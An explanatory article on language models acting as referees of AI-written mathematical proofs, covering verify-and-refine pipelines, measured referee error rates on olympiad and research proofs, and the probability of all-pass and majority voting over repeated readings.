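# Language Models as Referees of AI-Written Proofs: Repeated Checking, Author Rebuttal and Their Limits

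## What does it mean to use a language model as a referee?

A model referee is a language model instructed to read a mathematical proof and report its errors. Many systems that write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose now include one. One call to a model drafts the proof, and another reads the draft much as a journal referee or an examiner would. Depending on the result, the system returns the proof, revises it or discards it. Researchers also call this component a "verifier" or a "judge".

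A reading is one run of a model referee on one proof, and it can go wrong in two ways. A missed error is a real error that the reading fails to report. A false objection is a reported error that is not an error or does not affect the proof. To deal with both, designers have borrowed two remedies from academic peer review. They run the check several times, and they let the author answer the objections. The author here is also a language model, often the same one as the referee.

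### Why an ordinary-language proof needs a reader

A program can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the known one, but it can't check a proof this way. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), which presents a set of olympiad benchmarks from Google DeepMind, gives an example. The problem was to find every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 model started from a linear function, g(x) = ax + b, worked out a = 5 and b = 0, and concluded that g(x) = 5x was the only solution. The answer is correct, but the argument doesn't rule out nonlinear functions, a gap that can only be found by reading the steps. In a competition, the proof would earn few points or none.

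Reading the steps takes judgement, because proofs in ordinary language leave things out. Sun (2026) points out in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* that mathematicians skip routine algebra and elementary deductions to keep a text readable. The reader has to decide whether each omission is harmless. Luong and colleagues accept that this makes grading partly subjective, since two competent people may differ on whether a claim has enough detail behind it. The reader also needs to know the conventions of the field. One of the research-level proofs in Sun's test set concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, and specialists in that area assume such groups are linear without saying so. Sun's model-based checker did not supply this assumption, so it failed to verify a proof that experts had judged valid.

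Checking a formal proof doesn't require this kind of judgement. The proof's author writes it in a language such as Lean, where every inference must be explicit, and a small program checks each inference mechanically. Formalizing research proofs still takes a lot of work, according to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), and this is one reason people still check proofs written in prose.

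### The pipeline of Huang and Yang

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop in which one off-the-shelf model serves as both author and referee, with only the prompt changing. They built it for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six proof problems worth seven points each. Their first experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search, code or other tools.

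The loop begins with a draft. In the opening prompt, Huang and Yang put rigour ahead of the answer and count a correct answer from flawed reasoning as a failure. If the model cannot finish the problem, they tell it to present only partial results it can prove, such as a lemma, one case of a case analysis, or a bound. Even so, most of the first drafts were of low quality.

In the next step, self-improvement, the model gets its own draft back with a short instruction to review it, correct errors and fill gaps. One reason for this step is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning in one call, and an olympiad problem can use them all. A second call lets the model use up to 32,768 more.

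A fresh call to the model then acts as the referee. Prompted to act as an IMO grader, it checks the solution step by step and produces a bug report, which lists the objections from that reading. The referee has to find problems and leave the repairs to the author. For each objection, it quotes the faulty passage, describes the problem, and assigns it to one of two classes.

The first class, critical errors, consists of false statements and invalid inferences that break the proof. The example in the prompt is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0 because 2 is not greater than 4. When the referee finds a critical error, it explains what is wrong and stops checking anything that depends on it. It still checks independent parts of the solution, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

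A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks sufficient argument. The prompt's example is a proof that swaps a limit and an integral without showing uniform convergence or anything else that would justify the swap. The referee explains the gap, then assumes the step's conclusion and checks everything that follows.

A justification gap can be serious, so the two classes do not rank flaws by severity. In the functional equation above, the missing proof that g(x) = 5x is the only solution counts as a justification gap because the claim is true, but proving it was nearly the whole problem.

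After the bug report, an optional review deletes objections that are not genuine, and the author receives the rest. The author then corrects the proof, using a prompt that includes a warning that the evaluator may have misunderstood the solution or made a mistake. The author should improve the proof where it agrees with an objection, and add detailed explanation where it disagrees, so that the misunderstanding does not recur. This added explanation serves as a rebuttal, meaning an author's answer to an objection, whether by argument or by revising the text. Here the author can rebut only by revising the text, because the referee's prompt includes the problem and the solution, but not the previous bug report or a reply to it.

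The corrected proof goes back to the referee, and the system accepts it only after five passed readings in a row. Luong and colleagues, who later ran the released code, report that any failed reading sends the proof back for correction and restarts the count. Since the author changes the text only after a failure, all five passes concern the same final version. They also report that ten failures in a row end the run without a solution, and that a run has at most 30 rounds. They allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem, until at least one returned a proof. In the code repository, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver*, Yang and Huang (2025) set the default to ten runs and suggest ten to twenty for harder problems.

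The all-pass rule, also known as pessimistic verification, accepts a proof only if every reading passes it. The milder majority rule requires only that more than half do. Later systems have kept the all-pass rule and increased the number of readings. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) requires eight passes out of eight. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) require sixteen out of sixteen, eight from each of two differently trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They note that an accepted proof has met an internal criterion and may still be wrong.

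### Two kinds of error and a confusing vocabulary

Luong and colleagues also built an automatic grader, and its failures illustrate both kinds of referee error. The grader had an easier job than a referee, since its prompt included a reference solution and marking guidelines. In one case, the proof showed, in effect, that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C. The grader missed the error.

False objections are harder to identify than missed errors. In one case, a model solved a geometry problem by an unexpected route, but its key lemma omitted a necessary condition, that a certain segment must have a fixed slope. The lemma was false as written, though its proof was immediate once the condition was restored. The human grader gave the solution six points out of seven, while the automatic grader marked all of it wrong. Whether that counts as a false objection depends on how much a repairable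 slip affects a proof, and reasonable graders will not always agree. Any measured rate of false objections is therefore somewhat imprecise.

The miss rate, q, is the chance that a reading passes a flawed proof. The false-rejection rate, f, is the chance that a reading rejects a correct one. The base rate, p, is the share of submitted proofs that are correct before any check. It matters because a pass from the same referee is weaker evidence when most of the submitted proofs are wrong.

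Both q and f describe the verdict on the whole proof, and a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof has a false lemma, and in one reading the referee misses it but objects to a sound calculation elsewhere. The reading counts as a success for q because it rejects a wrong proof, but in a pipeline that revises proofs, its bug report would lead the author to rewrite the wrong passage. For this reason, *AdvancedMathBench* trains its referee with rewards for agreeing with an expert's account of the proof as well as for reaching the correct verdict.

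Correlated errors are mistakes that several readings share more often than they would if the readings were independent. A validator is a separate model call that judges whether one stated objection is real and serious. It is a specific version of the optional review in the Huang and Yang loop. For example, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* rejects a proof only if independent validation confirms at least one of the reported errors.

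The literature has no settled names for the two kinds of referee error, and papers use "false negative" in opposite senses. Huang and Yang use it for an alleged error that is not one. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality, similarly uses "false negative" for a rejection that was too strict and "false positive" for an acceptance that was too lenient. But Sun uses "dangerous false negatives" for flawed steps that the checker lets through, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on checking proofs in economic theory, follows that convention. In the first convention, the "positive" outcome is a proof that passes, while in the second, as in a medical test, it is the detection of a fault. A reader who compares false-negative rates across papers may therefore mistake the share of good proofs rejected for the share of bad proofs accepted. Moshkov and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by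 using "false accept" and "false reject" for verdicts. For individual errors, "missed error" and "false objection" also avoid it.

### The argument that the loop tolerates a bad referee

Huang and Yang accept that their referee makes mistakes, but claim that the pipeline is robust to them. If one reading misses an error, the next may still catch it. If a reading raises a false objection, the review of the bug report may delete it. If a false objection still reaches the author, who considers the report item by item, the author can disagree and rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. They compare this with peer review, where an author does well to clarify the wording when a human referee misjudges correct mathematics.

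Requiring five passes gives the referee five chances to catch an error, but also five chances to raise a false objection, any one of which resets the count. With repetition alone, a referee that often objects to sound steps would keep correct proofs in the loop until the run expired. The review and the rewriting are meant to make false objections rare enough that a correct proof can pass five times in a row.

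Each part also rests on an assumption. Repeated checking helps only if each new reading has a decent chance of catching the error. A model that cannot recognize an error will miss it on the fifth reading as easily as on the first, and in this pipeline the same model writes and checks the proof. The review and the rebuttal assume that a model can tell a false objection from a true one, but false objections arise because the model has confused the two. The author model is also free to reject correct objections. If it does, it will add explanation around a broken step, and the next reading will be of a longer, more confident text with the same error.

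Huang and Yang's evidence about the referee consists of observations from using it. They report that it seldom missed a critical error, and that when it did, a few more runs would very likely catch it. The errors it flagged as critical were not always critical, but the passages nearly always needed some revision. Some of the justification gaps it reported would look trivial to a mathematician. They give no counts of readings, missed errors or false objections, so q and f can't be estimated from their report, and the robustness claim rests on their experience with the system. They did measure how well the whole pipeline scored.

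### What the pipeline scored

Huang and Yang report complete solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad with each of three base models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. (They put this at about 85.7 per cent, which matches 36 of 42 points, or full marks on five problems and one point on the sixth.) Their earliest Gemini solutions used general hints to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Later runs solved both without hints but used more computation. None of the three models solved Problem 6, which is about covering a square board with rectangular tiles. Gemini's attempt assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares. This was a critical error that invalidated the rest of the proof, because a tile can extend past the uncovered square in one row and stop short of the one in another.

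For comparison, they cite much lower scores from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, where GPT-5 reached 38.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6 and Grok-4 21.4. (The table in *MathArena* gives Grok-4 5.0 of 42 points, or about 12 per cent, so the cited figure is, if anything, too high.) For these baselines, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had each model write 32 proofs for each problem and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human experts graded the winner. The baseline therefore already included a good deal of checking by a model. One of the human graders looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that the scores would have dropped below 10 per cent without the selection. But a tournament has to produce a winner even if all 32 proofs are wrong, and it repairs nothing, whereas the Huang and Yang loop can reject every draft and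 shows the author where to look for errors.

The gap between the two sets of scores is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is uneven. Independent experts marked the baseline proofs, while the evidence for the pipeline's proofs is their text, which Huang and Yang print in full for anyone to check. The 2025 problems were also public by the time OpenAI released GPT-5, so the safeguard against a model having seen them in training does not cover GPT-5.

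The MathArena team, which had not designed the system, ran a cleaner test of it. They ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code became public. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the model alone. Those scores would have ranked third and 92nd among the 434 human participants.

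As an olympiad record the 2025 result has since been overtaken. In July 2026 The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported full marks for models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. The question of what acceptance by the loop is worth has aged less, and on that the most informative figures come from Luong and colleagues. They ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60 proof problems, and human experts graded the output:

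| Problem set | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (30 problems) | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced (30 problems) | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Of the advanced set, 18 newly written problems | 15.9% | 17.5% |

The pipeline helped on both sets, but it hardly raised the score on the newly written problems. On the advanced set it returned proofs for 28 of the 30 problems, and each proof had passed five readings in a row. Together these proofs earned 24.8 per cent of the available points, or about 52 out of 210. Each problem was worth seven points, so at most seven of the 28 proofs can have been fully correct, and at least 21 fell short of full marks.

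Those 21 flawed proofs do not give a miss rate, because nobody recorded how many flawed drafts the referee rejected. The low base rate also matters, because a model that earns 17.6 per cent of the points unaided gives its referee mostly wrong proofs, and with up to 100 parallel runs a flawed proof has many chances to pass. Even so, on problems near the limit of the model's ability, a proof that passed five readings could be more likely wrong than right.

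## How often does a single reading go wrong?

Researchers measure the miss rate and the false-rejection rate on a set of correct and flawed proofs that human experts have already graded. They run a model referee once on each proof and compare its verdicts with the grades.

Many studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. In terms of the two error rates, it equals 1 − (q + f)/2. A referee that passes everything scores 50 per cent, even if few of the proofs are flawed, and a coin toss scores the same on average. The score doesn't show which kind of error a referee makes. A referee with a score of 80 per cent may pass 40 per cent of flawed proofs and reject no correct ones, or it may reject 40 per cent of correct proofs and pass no flawed ones.

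### Six models on olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as referees on three sets of olympiad-level proofs, which language models had written and human experts had graded. Two were leading commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were smaller models with downloadable weights, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3.5. Each model saw the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or marking scheme, and had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

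Balanced accuracy, averaged over the proof sets and three prompts, ranged from 76.6 per cent for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. Even for the best referee, then, q and f add up to about 25 percentage points. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their miss rates were on average 13.3 points higher than the commercial models', while the false-rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

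Naik and colleagues also gave each proof to the same model three times with the same prompt and measured how often all three verdicts agreed, which they call self-consistency. On one of the proof sets, the smaller Qwen3.5 model gave the same verdict all three times for only 76.8 per cent of the proofs, even with the prompt that suited it best. For nearly a quarter of the proofs, then, the verdict depended on which reading was used. The smaller models were up to 25 points less consistent than the commercial ones, and more reasoning effort made every model more consistent. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a model that misses the same error three times counts as consistent on that proof.

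The choice of prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Of the three prompts, one gave minimal instructions, one gave a marking rubric, and one, called GIMO, required a strict step-by-step evaluation. Under GIMO, the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort fell by 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy averages two rates, so the miss rate q and the false rejection rate f must together have risen by about 55 points. GIMO pushed the miss rates of most models close to zero, so the increase must be in f, which means GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may overlook the overall structure of a proof, which often resolves apparent local inconsistencies. They also caution that the low miss rate may mean little, because a model that rejects nearly every proof will have a low miss rate even if it finds no real errors.

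An error rate therefore belongs to a model and a prompt together. Anyone who rewrites the referee's instructions needs to measure both rates again.

### How a flawed proof gets through

Naik and colleagues read the explanations behind wrong acceptances and found two patterns that recurred across all the models. In one, the referee repeats the flawed reasoning and validates it. In their example, the larger GPT-OSS model accepted a proof that combines inequalities in an invalid way, without examining it further. An elementary version of such a mistake is to conclude from x < 5 and y < 3 that x − y < 2, which fails for x = 4 and y = 0. A referee that checks this step by repeating the subtraction gets the same result and misses the error.

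In the other pattern, the referee silently supplies an argument that the proof lacks. In one example, a proof's case analysis was incomplete, and the same model invented the core missing justification. Suppose a proof has to show that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n, but it treats only numbers of the form 3k and 3k + 1. A capable reader sees that 3k + 2 works too, because n + 1 is then a multiple of 3, and may move on without recording that the proof omits this case. Filling small gaps is a normal part of reading mathematics, but when the gap is the central step, a referee that fills it passes an incomplete proof.

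*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cases in which Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted flawed reasoning. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point, then compared coefficients as if it held everywhere. (The polynomials x and x² are equal at x = 1, but their coefficients differ.) In another, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number α, which was not an even integer, as an integer m plus a remainder and argued by cases, but it left out the case where m is even and the remainder is small.

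The model is sometimes capable of finding such errors. With twelve specialised prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model found nearly all the errors in a sample of flawed proofs.

### Two collections of graded proofs

Pandit and colleagues built the Hard2Verify collection, which has a label for every proof step. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution to each of 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. After removing badly formatted output, they kept 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. They planted no errors by hand, because a referee in real use faces the mistakes that models make on their own.

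Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the steps. Each proof went through one round of annotation and three of review. Annotators had the official solution but were instructed to accept other valid approaches. If a step invoked a theorem, they had to verify its conditions, and if it claimed that a case follows "similarly", they had to confirm that it does. A step that relied on an earlier error counted as wrong even if its own calculation was right, and one wrong step made the whole proof wrong. The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong by this standard.

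GPT-5 did best among the 29 referees tested. It rejected 93.7 per cent of the flawed proofs and accepted 85.7 per cent of the correct ones, which makes q about 6 per cent and f about 14 per cent. The percentages correspond to 158 flawed and 42 correct proofs, so the estimate of f is based on only six rejections, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 28 per cent. Weaker referees were more prone to accepting flawed proofs. GPT-4.1 accepted about 80 per cent of them, along with all but one of the correct proofs.

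Finding the error was harder than rejecting the proof. In Pandit and colleagues' test, GPT-5 correctly identified the first wrong step in only 62.7 per cent of the flawed proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer run on the same collection with the small model GPT-5.4 mini, in which eight pooled readings flagged around 90 per cent of the wrong steps.

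IMO-GradingBench, one of the three sets in the study by Naik and colleagues, comes from Luong and colleagues. While preparing for the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind had human experts grade the output of many internal models on the 30 advanced problems of its proof benchmark. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 of these solutions, each marked from 0 to 7. Luong and colleagues grouped the marks as correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0), and chose the solutions so that the four categories are about equal in size.

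The first models tested had to name the category without seeing a reference solution. OpenAI's o3 was right most often, in 54.0 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad could solve most of the problems but was still mediocre at marking individual solutions. Its marks were off by an average of 18.4 per cent of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of seven, which was the smallest average error among these models.

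These results look poor beside one from the automatic grader that Luong and colleagues built in the same work. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.93 on the advanced problems. But the grader had a reference solution, and averaging over 30 problems lets errors in individual marks cancel out. A grader can rank models well and still be unreliable about a particular proof, which is what a referee has to judge.

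Newer models do better on the simpler question of whether a proof deserves full marks. On IMO-GradingBench, Naik and colleagues report a miss rate of 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort and 5 per cent for GPT-5.2 at high effort. They also describe 14 per cent as "well below" the GPT-5.2 figure, so either the number or the wording is wrong. Every referee in that comparison rejected at least 14 per cent of the correct proofs.

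### Proofs of Euclid's propositions

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the errors that a model reports are real. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. A separate AI judge then compared each of the 1,395 proofs with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation and looked for logical defects.

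The judge reported errors in 29 proofs, 18 from its general check and 11 from a separate check for contradictory positions of points, lines and circles. Two experts who co-wrote the study reviewed all 29 and confirmed 26. The three objections they rejected all concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10, which were given to the model as statements about square numbers only. Heath's proofs also cover cubes, and the judge had treated the absence of cubes as a missing case. A reference proof that proves more than the problem requires can cause false objections.

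About 90 per cent of the reported errors were therefore real, and the false-rejection rate was three proofs out of well over a thousand. The judge's instructions help explain this. In the general check, it failed any proof that omitted a required case or cited a proposition not yet proved. Otherwise it had to presume the reasoning valid unless it found and could convincingly document an unsupported assertion, a circular citation or an invalid inference. The experts read the judge's explanation along with each proof, which may have inclined them to agree with it.

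Such instructions would be expected to raise the miss rate, which the study barely measured. Apart from the reported errors, the experts reviewed only 18 proofs, drawn at random from the 371 that took a different route from Heath's. They found all 18 valid, but a sample that small could contain no errors even if about 15 per cent of the 371 proofs were wrong. The judge also passed 64 proofs without analysing their reasoning because they cited exactly the same results as Heath. The study reports no errors for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but that finding relies on the judge alone.

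### What counts as an error

The measured rates also depend on how strict the labels are. Naik and colleagues counted only a mark of 7 as correct, so about a third of the "flawed" proofs in IMO-GradingBench are proofs the graders considered almost correct. Under this rule, a referee that passes a six-point proof with a small slip is counted as missing an error. When Naik and colleagues also counted six-point proofs as correct, the balanced accuracy and self-consistency of most models changed on the same proofs.

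*AdvancedMathBench* counts a proof as wrong only if it contains a fatal error, one that invalidates the argument. Its test for referees, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Annotators separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation that a minor correction would fix. They read each proof to the end, because the earliest mistake in a model's proof is often trivial and the serious one comes later. If a referee rejects a proof whose only fault is a recoverable slip, VerifierBench counts this as a false rejection, but Hard2Verify counts it as correct because its labels treat a proof with any wrong step as wrong.

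Human graders don't fully agree either. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark the resulting 48 proofs. The experts gave the same mark to 58 per cent of the proofs and came within one point of each other on 85 per cent. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks. Ospanov and colleagues cite human agreement of about 90 per cent on competition proofs marked simply right or wrong. Some of a good referee's apparent errors are therefore judgements that a second expert might have agreed with, and some are mistakes in the labels, which repeated checking has occasionally exposed.

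### From competition problems to research

Referees' error rates also depend on the proofs they check. In Hard2Verify, the three models that wrote the solutions also served as referees, and each caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author. Stronger authors make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot, so a miss rate measured on proofs from last year's models may be too low for proofs from this year's.

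The table sets the results of Pandit and colleagues on olympiad proofs beside those of *AdvancedMathBench* on university-level proofs.

| Referee | Proofs | Flawed proofs passed (q) | Correct proofs rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Hard2Verify | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard2Verify | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard2Verify | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hard2Verify | 20.3% | 11.9% |
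| GPT-OSS-120B | VerifierBench | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | VerifierBench | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VerifierBench | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VerifierBench | 62.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B appears in both halves, and its miss rate is three times as high on the university-level proofs. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5, but it missed four times as large a share of flawed proofs on VerifierBench as GPT-5 did on Hard2Verify. The prompts, labelling rules and selection of proofs all differ. To build VerifierBench, the researchers ran a model referee several times on each candidate proof, removed the easy cases, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The miss rates on VerifierBench therefore apply to difficult cases and would probably be lower on an ordinary stream of proofs. A referee given mostly plausible proofs may still miss flaws at similarly high rates.

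GPT-5.5 was better at rejecting flawed proofs than at explaining what was wrong with them. It rejected 73.3 per cent of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1 per cent with an explanation that matched the experts' account of the error. About a quarter of its justified rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

Research proofs present difficulties that competition proofs don't. A competition problem is self-contained, its solution fits on a few pages, and the organisers know that an elementary proof exists. A research proof may be much longer, and it relies on published theorems whose exact conditions the referee must know or look up. There may also be no reference solution.

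Barkallah and colleagues assembled two collections to test referees on such material. The larger has 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced corrections, with 109 known errors. After eight readings of each paper, GPT-5.4 mini had missed about 40 per cent of the errors, so a single reading must have missed at least that share on average. The number of false objections is unknown, because an objection that matches no announced correction may point to an error that the authors never disclosed.

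Their other collection has fuller labels but only 16 proofs. These are attempts by AI systems at problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own research and then referee the answers. Barkallah and colleagues kept 13 proofs that every referee had sent back for major revision and three that every referee had found essentially flawless. They allowed GPT-5.5 to search the web and told it to check definitions, verify the use of every cited result, and look for counterexamples. In one reading it found 54 per cent of the 24 errors that the human referees had reported, and 76 per cent of its objections matched a reported error. The 54 per cent can't be converted directly into a miss rate for whole proofs, because a model that finds only one of a proof's three errors will still reject it. Three correct proofs are too few to estimate f, and leaving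 out the proofs on which the human referees disagreed probably made the task easier.

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, cheaper model, wrote for three First Proof questions. All eight relied on an important claim without adequate justification. One proof introduced the equivalence of two probability measures as a "fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the question, but the rest of the argument followed correctly from it, so a referee who didn't know the field could check every inference and find nothing to object to. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a second model judge whether each claim needed support. This found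 unsupported claims in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions fail, without using any such phrase.

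## What would repetition guarantee if readings were independent?

How much Huang and Yang's repeated checks can achieve depends on how the readings are related. The simplest assumption is that they are independent, meaning that once we know whether a proof is flawed or correct, one reading's verdict gives no information about any other's. The effect of repetition then depends only on q, f and the number of readings, k.

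Suppose a referee has a miss rate of q = 0.3 and a false-rejection rate of f = 0.1, and reads each proof k = 5 times. Suppose also that only one submitted proof in ten is correct (p = 0.1). The miss rate is close to GPT-5.5's 26.7 per cent on VerifierBench, although that model had a higher false-rejection rate. The low share of correct proofs fits problems near the limit of the author model's ability.

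### The all-pass rule

A flawed proof passes the all-pass rule only if every reading misses its errors. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so this happens with probability qᵏ. Here that is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single reading. A correct proof passes only if no reading falsely rejects it, which has probability (1 − f)ᵏ = 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the rule also rejects about four in ten correct proofs.

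More readings reduce both figures. With the sixteen readings that Moshkov and colleagues require, a referee with f = 0.1 would accept only 18.5 per cent of correct proofs. Accepting 90 per cent of them would require f to be below 0.7 per cent. In a pipeline that revises and resubmits proofs, a rejection isn't final, but flawed proofs also get further attempts.

The rule requires few readings because the system can stop at the first failure. In the example, a flawed proof needs 1.4 readings on average and a correct one 4.1, so the overall average is about 1.7 readings per submitted proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) lists this efficiency as one of the advantages of strict checking.

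### The majority rule and Condorcet's theorem

Under the majority rule, a flawed proof gets through if at least three of the five readings pass it. The probability that exactly j of k readings pass it is C(k, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ. The factor C(k, j) counts the ways to choose which j readings pass, and the rest is the probability of each such outcome. Adding up the cases of three, four and five passes gives

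10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002,

or 16.3 per cent before rounding. For a correct proof, 0.9 takes the place of 0.3 and 0.1 the place of 0.7, and the sum is 99.1 per cent. The majority rule therefore keeps almost every correct proof, but it only about halves the share of flawed ones that get through.

The French mathematician Condorcet studied this kind of vote in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, concerns a group that chooses between two alternatives, one of them correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability of voting correctly, that this probability exceeds one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches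 1. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near the individual probability, which is more than half.

A referee has two such probabilities, 1 − q on flawed proofs and 1 − f on correct ones. The version of the theorem that fits this case requires the votes to be independent given the true state and each voter to be right more than half the time in both states, so q and f must each be below one half. The example meets this condition, so a large enough panel would make both errors rare. With 15 readings, the majority rule would pass 5 per cent of flawed proofs. It would need 45 readings to reach the 0.24 per cent that the all-pass rule achieves with five, but would then reject almost no correct proofs.

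A referee can be right most of the time and still fail this condition. On VerifierBench, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62.1 per cent of the flawed proofs and rejected 3.6 per cent of the correct ones. If half the submitted proofs were correct, a referee with those rates would be right about 67 per cent of the time. A majority of five independent readings would pass 72 per cent of the flawed proofs, which is worse than a single reading, and a majority of a very large panel would pass nearly all of them. Requiring all five readings to pass a proof would let through only 9 per cent of the flawed proofs and keep 83 per cent of the correct ones. For a pass to count in a proof's favour, q only has to be smaller than 1 − f, so that flawed proofs pass less often than correct ones.

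### How far to trust an accepted proof

The share of flawed proofs that pass is not the share of passed proofs that are flawed. Bayes' rule connects the two. If a rule accepts a share A of correct proofs and a share B of flawed ones, then an accepted proof is correct with probability

pA / (pA + (1 − p)B).

Out of 1,000 submitted proofs in the example, 100 are correct and 900 flawed:

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
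|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Majority of five | 99 | 147 | 40% |
| At least four of five | 92 | 28 | 77% |
| All five | 59 | 2 | 96% |

The majority rule rejects about 84 per cent of flawed proofs and accepts about 99 per cent of correct ones, yet most of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Flawed proofs outnumber correct ones nine to one, so the roughly 16 per cent of flawed proofs that it accepts outnumber all the correct proofs.

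The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any reading, the odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 9. Each pass multiplies the odds by (1 − f)/q = 3, so five passes multiply them by 243, to 27 to 1. Each failure divides them by (1 − q)/f = 7. A rejection is therefore stronger evidence than a pass in this example. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* similarly argues that verdicts which identify an error carry more information. But which verdict is stronger depends on the referee. For GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, whose miss rate on flawed proofs was lower than its rejection rate on correct ones, a pass would multiply the odds by about 14 and a failure would divide them by less than 7.

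The base rate matters as much as the number of readings. If 90 per cent of the submitted proofs were correct, the odds would start at 9 to 1, and a single pass would raise them to 27 to 1. One pass would then justify as much confidence as five passes do when only 10 per cent are correct.

### Which rule is best

In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) analyse committees that accept a proposal if the votes in favour reach a quota. In their model, the best quota depends on the prior probability that the proposal is good, the harm from each kind of mistake, and the members' error rates on good and bad proposals. They prove that simple majority is the best quota for an odd-sized committee when good and bad proposals are equally likely, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and members err equally often on each kind of proposal. Proof checking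 seldom meets these conditions, since most drafts on a hard problem are wrong, q and f differ, and publishing a false theorem may do more harm than discarding a true one.

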